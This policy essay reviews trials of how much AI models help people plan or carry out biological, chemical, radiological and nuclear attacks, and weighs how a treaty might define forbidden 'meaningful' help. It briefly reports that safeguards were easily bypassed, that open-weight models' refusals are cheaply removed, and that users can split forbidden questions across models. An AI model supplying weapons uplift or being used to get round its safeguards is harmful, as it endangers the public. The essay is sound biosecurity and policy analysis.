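*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the best-known early test, run for RAND, an American research institute. Fifteen teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Every team had the internet, and some, chosen at random, also had an AI model. Plans made with and without AI were about equally viable. Gupta and colleagues, whose own trial covers all four weapon types, give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large almost two times in three. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, according to RAND's summary.

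In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial called *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) It involved 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the web. The GPT-4 users gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI described the gain as a mild uplift at most.

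These two results do not prove that chatbots were harmless. Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were so limited that they were better treated as a guide to future research than as definitive. He was right, at least about the RAND study. It had only fifteen teams, so AI would have had to make a very large difference for anyone to detect it.

Most of the later trials were even smaller. Gupta and colleagues list a comparison by Anthropic with 30 experts, which found no significant gain from its Claude 3 model. They also list an Anthropic laboratory exercise with eight people, which found none either. The results of another team's laboratory pilot, with five people in each group, favoured AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

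The first clear gain in a developer's own testing came in 2025, when Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people on tasks that stood in for obtaining a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants can change the ratio a lot. Still, the result influenced Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

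### Questions on a screen

By then researchers could also see that the models knew a great deal. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed, measures how well people and models can fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. To score a point, they must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of the experts on questions within their own specialties.

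The experts' score understates their ability, because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, which is the first thing many scientists would do. Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection used only the questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 in its version of the test.

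Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether untrained people can get this knowledge out of the models. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI.

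That is a large effect, partly because the novices did so badly alone. Even with AI, they scored only 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have used the models better than the average person would. Even so, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Safeguards made little difference in this trial. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Safeguards are even less of an obstacle with open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, reports that her team found several of these models nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap.

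### The laboratory trial

Making a virus takes laboratory work as well as information, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions five days a week and worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease.

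The researchers gave participants the goal of each task but no instructions, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and 76 to a group with the internet but with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

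The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. For growing cells alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

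Because so few people finished, the main result is much less informative than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without it. The model gives a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI might have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The team decided on this analysis after the trial had ended, which makes it less trustworthy than the main result. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the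 findings give some assurance that there was no large effect. This seems fair for untrained people using the models of mid-2025.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Whether newer models would help more depends on why people in the trial failed. Biologists often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something many times, which written instructions convey badly. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single chatbot, which fits this explanation. So does the finding that people who used the chatbots more did not do better. If missing skill was the main obstacle, a chatbot with better answers would change little.

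But the chatbots were also often wrong. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent bad advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. In one case, they chose the right DNA fragments and method where the older models had chosen the wrong ones.

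This is a good reason not to treat the trial as a measure of today's risk, but it isn't evidence that today's novices would succeed, because they may be unable to follow even good advice. No team appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Reflection did run a small trial with novices for its Beam model, but it compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, and found no gain. The trial tested whether Beam adds anything to what people can already download, but not how much either model adds to a search engine. If every developer used the previous model as its baseline, each could report no gain while the help available to the public kept growing.

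Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* makes the best case for scepticism. Making a biological weapon takes many steps in sequence, and AI mostly helps with the research and planning at the start. If there were seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed less than 1% of the time, and help with a few steps would barely change that.

By the same arithmetic, if AI raised the chance of success to 70% at two of the seven steps, the whole attempt would succeed about 1.5% of the time. If it did so at all seven, the figure would be about 8%, ten times the original. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on AI being useless for most of the physical steps. In Hong's trial, the gains were small and uncertain but spread over nearly every step the researchers tracked. The trial didn't test whether AI helps with obtaining materials, setting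 up a laboratory, or anything after producing the virus.

### What developers and reviewers have concluded

The large AI companies have policies that promise extra safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. In 2025, three of these companies acted on their biological and chemical thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

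| Developer | Model | Decision | What the company claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking | Treated as "High capability" | A precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Released under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections | Tests did not show that the model had reached the threshold, but further tests might |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Additional mitigations | The model had set off an early warning for the threshold |

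None of the three claimed to have shown that its model had crossed the line. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because they could not rule it out, which is a much lower standard than showing that a model helps. The decisions are sensible precautions, but campaigners overstate them when they cite them as proof that chatbots can already teach people to make weapons. Reflection rated the biological risk from Beam as limited.

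The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an independent review, calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It says controlled studies and new tests suggest that AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. The report was written before Hong and colleagues published their results. It mentions a further trial, funded by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, that had no results yet. This was probably Hong's trial, which the Forum helped to fund. Hong's trial has since weakened the case for a large effect in the laboratory, while Zhang's trial has strengthened the case for a large effect on knowledge.

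Experts still disagree about what this means in practice. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, according to the Greek outlet Enikos (2026), which summarised a *New York Times* analysis. He worries more about models trained directly on biological data. The same article reports that Anthropic had just blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some recent requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. These cases don't show how much the answers would have helped.

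### Chemical weapons

Nine of the ten earlier human studies that Gupta and colleagues compare with their own were wholly or mainly about biology. The chemical evidence consists largely of knowledge tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every leading model scored well above the human expert average of 43.3% on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge. Most of the models also answered openly harmful chemistry questions. One version of Alibaba's Qwen refused only 1.3% of them, while a small Llama model from Meta refused 92.7%. Refusal seems to depend on how a developer trains a model, and a small model can refuse as reliably as a large one.

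In their trial of written attack plans, Gupta and colleagues also found that expert-quality answers need not amount to uplift. Experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans written with AI contained expert-quality instruction. Yet people with AI wrote plans that were technically no better, by the study's standard, than those of people with a search engine. When people used AI to revise an existing plan, it improved operational aspects such as avoiding detection, but not enough to reach the threshold.

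Attackers have never needed AI to use chemicals. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 387 chemical plots, of which 214 led to the release of an agent but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. An AI model could therefore be dangerous by making chemical attacks more lethal, even if it added little to their number. A trial of written plans can give only a rough idea of how much more lethal, because graders have to estimate the casualties.

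### Radiological weapons

Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material benefit for radiological attacks using data from 120 of their 527 participants. Some participants worked with AI throughout, some worked without it, and a third group wrote a plan with a search engine and revised it with AI the next day. The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written with AI from the start and for plans revised with it.

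Two expert panels estimated the average chance that an AI-assisted radiological plan would deliver its weapon, and the lower estimate was 23%. Historically, 3 of 42 known radiological plots, or about 7%, led to the use of an agent. The comparison is weak because the historical rate, based on only three successes, is very uncertain, and because the experts were grading a plan on paper, without the arrests, accidents and second thoughts that stop real plots.

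Amazon ran the study on one of its models before release, then trained the model to address the problems it found and updated its filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The public therefore never had the version that gave the benefit. No other published trial has checked whether other companies' models give a similar benefit.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons differ because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, together known as fissile material. Producing either takes large industrial plants or reactors, which few states have, and governments guard the product closely. Even with a perfect explanation of how a bomb works, a terrorist group could not build one without fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

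For this reason, Gupta and colleagues tested nuclear smuggling rather than weapon construction. Participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. AI gave them no substantial benefit. Experts put the plans' average chance of success at 8%. The historical rate was 17%, based on 23 known thefts or illicit transfers, in 19 of which the authorities recovered the material. The real rate could be higher, since undetected thefts would not be counted.

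This trial has produced no published evidence that AI helps private groups towards a nuclear weapon, and there is a strong physical reason to expect that it helps them little. That reason does not apply to governments. A state that already produces fissile material has overcome the main obstacle and might benefit from help with design or engineering. None of the trials tested that, and much of the relevant information on state programmes is secret.

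### Why the tests disagree

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. Their results differ largely because they measure different things.

Developers can run automated knowledge tests on every new model because the tests are cheap. These tests measure whether a model answers correctly when asked the right question. But experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice in a laboratory often doesn't know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. This partly explains how a model could beat 94% of virologists on a test and then fail to get beginners through an experiment.

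Red-teaming shows what a skilled and persistent user can get out of a model. In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test models for AI companies described their findings, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

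Relman and the companies could both be right about the answers. Public information can be scattered over hundreds of papers, and a chatbot that collects it saves a lot of work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio calls the difference between asking one question and hunting for the pieces "pretty stark". But red-teaming has no comparison group. Relman knows enough biology to recognise a good answer, so we can't learn from his experience what someone without that knowledge would have done with it, or what they would have found without the chatbot.

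Only trials with a comparison group measure uplift directly, but they are slow. Hong's participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, published reflections by one of the trial's authors on what such trials can add to safety testing. He had started from the gap between test scores and laboratory work, which the trial then confirmed.

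Researchers can't directly test how much AI helps people make these weapons, because they aren't allowed to have volunteers make one. Even a study of AI assistance with weapons could accidentally break national security law or the biological and chemical weapons treaties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Trials therefore use harmless stand-ins, and researchers have to guess how well success with these carries over to real weapons.

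The choice of participants may matter more than any of this. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with much training, reasoning that such people could already plan an attack without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields might also use AI to fill gaps in their expertise. If so, the trials have concentrated on the wrong people, and a null result for novices would not be very reassuring.

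Trials also report averages, while an attack needs only one capable person. In Hong's trial, five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so some beginners were already much better than the rest. The leading chatbots have many millions of users, and a trial with 77 people using AI can't show what the most able one in ten thousand would do with it. Most users have no wish to hurt anyone, and those who do seldom have the skill. No trial of this size can show whether AI is giving them that skill.

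## What would count as "meaningful" help in a treaty?

Governments, companies and scientists have described the help they want to stop as "meaningful", "substantial", "significant" or "material", but almost none of them has attached a number. Older weapons treaties leave "assist" undefined, but leaving "meaningful" undefined would work badly in a treaty on AI help. Judging whether help is meaningful depends on tests, and whoever designs a test can influence the result by choosing the volunteers, the task and the comparison. Drafters would therefore have to decide who receives the help, which part of the work it helps with, what it is compared with, how large the improvement must be, and what proof is required.

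### Help for whom, and with which step

Company rules mostly concern beginners, but definitions of a beginner differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on when a model needs extra protection, defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic has given undergraduate degrees in science or engineering as its example of a basic background. However, the trial of written attack plans by Gupta and colleagues excluded chemistry graduates from its chemical part as too expert, although they would have a basic background by Anthropic's example.

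This choice affects which models a treaty would catch. A model may do little for someone who has never worked in a laboratory but a lot for a trained researcher who lacks one skill. Some companies have added levels for help to trained people. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Google also considered help to experts separately, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

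It would be better for a treaty to name two groups, beginners and people trained in a neighbouring field, and to require tests with both, than to forbid help to "anyone", as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Testers would still have to choose which volunteers to recruit, and in practice a rule covering "anyone" would protect only against people like those volunteers.

Drafters must also decide whether a treaty should cover only help with both making and deploying a weapon, or help with either one. Anthropic's threshold concerned help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, and Amazon's concerns help to "reliably produce and deploy" one. OpenAI's "High" level requires only help to create a threat, so a model that helped people make an agent but not release it could cross OpenAI's line without crossing the other two. The Seoul ministers used "or", which is safer because an attacker may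 need help with only one stage. But almost any system helps with something, such as finding a supplier's address, so a treaty that uses "or" also needs a firm rule on how much help counts.

### What companies and legislatures have written

Laws and official codes use different measures from companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, concerns lower barriers for attackers and greater damage. Schwab and colleagues note that California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and ties its duties to "catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk partly by a number of casualties. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also uses a casualty figure. The state has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it closer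 to California's law.

| Text | Help to whom | With what | Compared with what | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Novices | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Experts, or no human at all | Developing a new threat, or making one without human intervention | Not stated | Enough to enable it |
| Anthropic, earlier threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, CBRN weapons | Not stated | "Significantly" |
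| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably producing and deploying CBRN weapons | Other public research or tools | "Material", with expert-level instruction |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Any stage from design to use of CBRN weapons | Not stated | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone | Creating or releasing CBRN weapons | Leaves out information that is public from non-AI sources | Expert-level assistance, with a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
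| New York, RAISE Act (2025 text) | Anyone | Creating or using CBRN weapons | Not stated | Materially enabling at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

The companies often change their wording. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them in 2026, and the latest revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

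The companies also wrote these thresholds as triggers for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls such rules "if-then" commitments. Even OpenAI's "Critical" level, at which the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, need not keep a model off the market. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed a model at that level for cyberattacks and set out the stronger safeguards for its release. A treaty that turned a company's threshold into a ban would be much harsher than the original.

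### From a wording to a test

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out that Amazon's policy put no number on "material uplift." Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, have since supplied one. Their six-step procedure for deciding whether a model exceeds such a threshold is the most detailed public one.

1. Choose the participants. Each must have passed at least one college-level course in the relevant field but not finished a degree in it. The nuclear part has no minimum, because beginners' courses teach little that would help a smuggler.
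2. Fix the attack. Participants must plan every stage, from getting materials to evading the authorities, and the aim must be at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario instead covers stealing and smuggling material for one weapon.
3. Make two comparisons. One sets plans written with AI against plans written with a search engine. The other compares a person's plan before and after revising it with AI.
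4. Have experts grade the plans without knowing which involved AI. They score the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of each stage, as if all the earlier stages had succeeded.
5. Test for a material gain, by the double condition of statistical significance and a tenth of the scale. One measure is enough if it passes in both comparisons, after a correction for testing many measures.
6. Apply three further checks. At least 10% of the AI-assisted plans must contain expert-level instruction, at least 70% must draw on detailed technical guidance from the model, and the plans' average chance of success must exceed the historical rate for such plots.

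The framework counts a model as exceeding the threshold only if it meets every test in the last two steps. In Amazon's study, only the radiological plans met them all.

This procedure is better than leaving "meaningful" undefined, because another team could repeat it and get a comparable answer. But some of the tests are not very useful. The team checked for technical guidance by searching for keywords, and more than 95% of plans in every category passed, so the check did little to distinguish between plans.

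Oddly, the historical comparison is most lenient towards AI help with the weapons that attackers already use most successfully. About 55% of known chemical plots led to the use of an agent, against 26% of biological plots and 7% of radiological ones, and the team set the bars at those levels. The radiological plans passed with an estimated 23% chance of delivery, which would have been too low to pass in the chemical or biological category. This did not change the study's verdicts, because neither the chemical nor the biological plans showed a material gain, but it could change verdicts under a treaty.

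There is also little historical data to draw on. None of the 89 biological plots in the database caused 100 or more casualties, so the team based its threshold for mass casualties on the four that had caused at least ten.

### Which baseline

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and developers do not agree on which one to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, the technology of a past year such as 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used. Even pre-AI baselines use different years, and OpenAI's is 2021.

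*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from rivals' models. Meta's framework reserves its "critical" level for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a strict reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical.

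OpenAI combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. Its threshold for biology and chemistry compares a model with the tools of 2021. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's policy lets it reduce its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. So a fixed threshold does not stop protections from weakening if the safeguards it requires can change.

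The argument for moving baselines has some merit. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, a second company that refuses to give it inconveniences honest chemists and stops hardly anyone else. Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But they find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

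The transport principle works because it allows no increase in risk. But AI companies accept a small increase with each new model, and a published model stays available after better ones arrive. Williams and colleagues call the result a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases add up unnoticed.

The EU's Code of Practice appears to let a developer consider how its model compares with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It is less clear whether the code also allows this when the developer decides on safeguards against misuse by users.

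### An invented example

*All the numbers in this example are invented.* Suppose researchers ask novices to complete a harmless task that stands in for making a weapon. With the tools of 2021, 1% succeed. With an open-weight model that anyone can download for free, 4% succeed, and with a company's new model, 5% succeed. The new model's uplift is fivefold against the frozen 2021 baseline, but only 1.25-fold against the moving baseline, which includes the free model.

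Suppose a treaty bans any model that more than doubles the success rate. The new model easily passes when compared with the free one. If its developer then publishes it, 5% becomes the baseline for the next model. Ten further releases, each with a success rate 1.25 times that of the last, would raise the rate to about 47%, and all of them would be legal. A limit in percentage points would have the same problem, because the treaty would still compare each model only with the one before it.

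The free model was four times as helpful as the tools of 2021, so it would have broken the same rule. Its developer may have released it before the treaty, or in a country that never joined. Either way, that one release would loosen the limit for every company in every member state. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that a company might also count the risk it expects from its competitors' future models. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would.

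A frozen baseline prevents this, but it bans far too much. If the baseline stays at its 2021 level, any system that lets more than 2% of novices succeed is illegal, even a chatbot at 3% that is worse than the free model and adds nothing to it. As ordinary software improves, more of it would cross the line, eventually including a decent chemistry tutor. In Zhang's trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet, so a twofold limit on that test would already make the leading general chatbots illegal.

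A test with its baseline frozen at 2021 also becomes harder to run over time. By 2035, researchers would have to reconstruct that year's internet and find volunteers who had not spent years learning from chatbots.

One compromise is to compare a model with everything available today except AI. California's law does something similar by excluding information that is public in similar form from sources other than AI models. This baseline would rise as textbooks and videos improve, but not with each new chatbot. Hong's laboratory trial used the same comparison when it blocked AI tools for the internet group. But search engines increasingly put AI-written answers at the top of the page, so researchers have to block those too. Many ordinary systems would still exceed this baseline, which is tolerable if developers then have to add safeguards, but much less so if the systems are banned.

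The choice of baseline also affects whether anyone can prove a violation. A trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 6,700 in each to detect the difference between 4% and 5%. Hong's trial, the largest of its kind, had 153 people in total. With a moving baseline, each difference would therefore be too small for any realistic trial to detect, even though the differences would matter when added together.

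### Ratios, added risk and expected harm

A ratio is the simplest limit to write, but it can mislead badly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The first is far worse because heart attacks kill many more people. The paper recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms. In the invented example, suppose the new model also raised the success rate of trained biologists from 30% to 45%. That is only 1.5 times as high, so it would stay within a twofold limit, but it adds 15 percentage points, compared with four for the novices.

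An absolute limit on added risk would deal with this case, but it still needs a baseline, and a sensible limit is hard to choose. Gupta and colleagues require a gain of at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points for a success rate. By that standard, the invented model would give novices no material uplift against either baseline, even though it made them five times as likely to succeed as people with 2021 tools.

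A cap on the total success rate, say 3%, would avoid the need for a baseline, but every new system would fail the test, even one that gave no help. The volunteers would normally also have the internet, where they could use the free model that already lets 4% of them succeed.

Risk managers in older industries would ask how much harm to expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that safety rules traditionally weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity, whereas AI developers mostly use a model's capability as a stand-in for both. A limit on expected harm would apply to the number of people who try, multiplied by their chance of success and the casualties from each success. If ten people a year tried and each success caused 100 casualties, expected casualties would be ten a year with the tools of 2021, 40 with the free model and 50 with the new model.

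On the invented figures, the rules give these results:

| Invented limit | Against the tools of 2021 | Against the free model |
|---|---|---|
| At most double the success rate | 5 times: banned | 1.25 times: allowed |
| At most 2 extra percentage points | 4 points: banned | 1 point: allowed |
| At most 3% in total | 5%: banned | 5%: banned |
| At most 5 extra casualties a year, if all ten attackers get the new model | 40: banned | 10: banned |
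| At most 5 extra casualties a year, if one attacker in ten gets it | 31: banned | 1: allowed |

The great advantage of the expected-harm rule is that only it distinguishes an open release from one in which the developer vets its customers. The model and the test results are the same in both cases, but the extra harm, measured against the free model, differs tenfold. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, argues more generally that a model's risk changes with the conditions of deployment. When the baseline is the tools of 2021, however, the rule attributes 31 extra casualties to the vetted model, including 27 that would come from the nine attackers using the free model.

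Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation. If there were one attacker instead of ten, the extra casualties from an open release would fall from ten to one, and the conclusion would reverse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how researchers try to fill such gaps. They estimate the risk without AI from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, then estimate how much AI adds. Very few attacks with mass-casualty weapons have succeeded, so estimates for these weapons would rest mostly on expert opinion. A government accused of breaking the treaty could dispute them by citing other experts.

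This method suits cyberattacks better, because criminals carry them out constantly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the same approach to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Insurers, police and security firms see enough of these cases to check estimates against real events. An expected-harm limit might therefore be workable for cyberattacks even though it is not for weapons. OpenAI instead based its cyber levels on what a model can do, without comparing it to a baseline. For example, a model reaches "High" if it can automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets.

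### Expert-level assistance

Given these difficulties, drafters might prefer to describe the forbidden help in words. A ban on "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, the phrase in California's law, needs no comparison group or fixed baseline year. The standard would also stay the same as other models improved, because it refers to a human expert. Judges already decide whether a doctor or an engineer met a professional standard. A panel of chemists could judge a chatbot's answers the same way in days, while a trial with a comparison group takes months.

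A ban on expert-level assistance would have been too broad in Amazon's study. Experts found expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans written with AI, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four exceeded the team's 10% threshold, so the ban would have covered a model that gave no confirmed material benefit for three of the four weapon types. This is not so surprising, since good textbooks also give expert-level instruction. Amazon's own policy narrows the standard to "interactive" instruction that also gives material uplift, so applying it would again require measuring uplift.

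The same standard could also allow too much. On the four-point scale that the graders used, the level below "expert" was "near expert", equivalent to a doctoral student or a teaching assistant. A treaty that banned only "expert" help would allow help at this level, even though most beginners would learn a great deal from a patient doctoral student who was always available.

Even so, a qualitative standard has an advantage in court. If a company released a model without safeguards, knowing that its own reviewers had rated the model's weapons advice as expert-level, a prosecutor would not need to show how much the advice improved anyone's chances. Cases where the expert advice was freely available would be doubtful, but an exception like California's would deal with many of them.

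### A rule on refusals

Participants in the Athens Roundtable discussion proposed an even simpler rule, which would prohibit answers that can help someone develop a CBRN weapon. Inspectors would send a system a set of requests and count how many it refused. The test would not require volunteers, a baseline or an estimate of casualties, and a small country could afford it.

Something close to this is already normal for nuclear weapons. According to OpenAI's framework, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because the law restricts the information and equipment. The company therefore trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building such weapons and measures how well they do so. Where uplift trials are illegal or impractical, a refusal rule may be the only kind available.

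Choosing the requests is difficult. If the list were published, developers could train their models on those questions and no others, and the most revealing questions would give attackers hints. Keeping it secret would leave developers guessing what the law required. The roundtable participants recognised part of this problem. The Future Society records that they called for groups of experts to turn specialist knowledge about weapons into vocabulary that AI developers could use in their filters.

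A user can also split a forbidden question into innocent ones, and can put some of those to a different model. Williams and colleagues cite research on people combining two models to do more harm than they could with either one alone. Each model could then comply fully with a refusal rule while the user still got everything they needed.

A rule without a measure of uplift would also forbid harmless answers, such as facts found in every pharmacology textbook. Drafters could exempt information that is already public, but they would then need to decide which sources count as public and whether those include other AI models. They would still be choosing a baseline, but one that is easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether a fact is in a library without running a trial.

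Refusal rules are most useful for systems that stay on a company's servers. Users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's refusals, so testing the published version would show very little. For open-weight models, a treaty would have to require tests of what the model can do once its refusals are removed. OpenAI already tests its models for dangerous abilities using versions that almost never refuse, and treats each result as a lower limit on what users might eventually get the models to do.

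### Relying on companies' own limits

The roundtable's participants also suggested, when discussing systems escaping control, that regulators should hold AI companies to the limits they have already set for themselves. Applied to weapons, this would spare governments from agreeing on a definition, and companies would find it hard to argue that the standard was impossible to meet. But companies can quickly rewrite these policies. Williams and colleagues found that the comparisons with competitors were mostly recent additions. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's first framework included them. A treaty tied to company policies would give every company a reason to weaken its policy. At most, it could stop a company from relaxing its limits without notifying a regulator.

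### Proof

Under any of these standards, the result depends on who has to prove what. Company thresholds leave much to judgement. OpenAI sets scores on its automated tests that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but an internal group decides based on "the totality of available evidence". That suits a company deciding how careful to be, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

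Requiring statistical proof of a gain creates a different problem. Small trials rarely find a significant difference, so developers would have an incentive to recruit as few volunteers as the rules allowed. The outcome would also depend on who had the burden of proof. Hong's trial estimated a gain of 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under a treaty that forbade more than a doubling, the models in that trial would pass if the regulator had to prove a breach, but fail if the developer had to prove that the true gain was less than double.

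For a ban on weapons help, the developer should carry at least part of this burden, because it controls the model and can pay for a larger trial. A fair rule might let a developer release a model without safeguards only if the top of the plausible range is below the limit, and require a regulator to prove a breach before imposing penalties. After an inconclusive test, the developer could still release the model, but would have to protect it as if it had exceeded the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this with their 2025 models.

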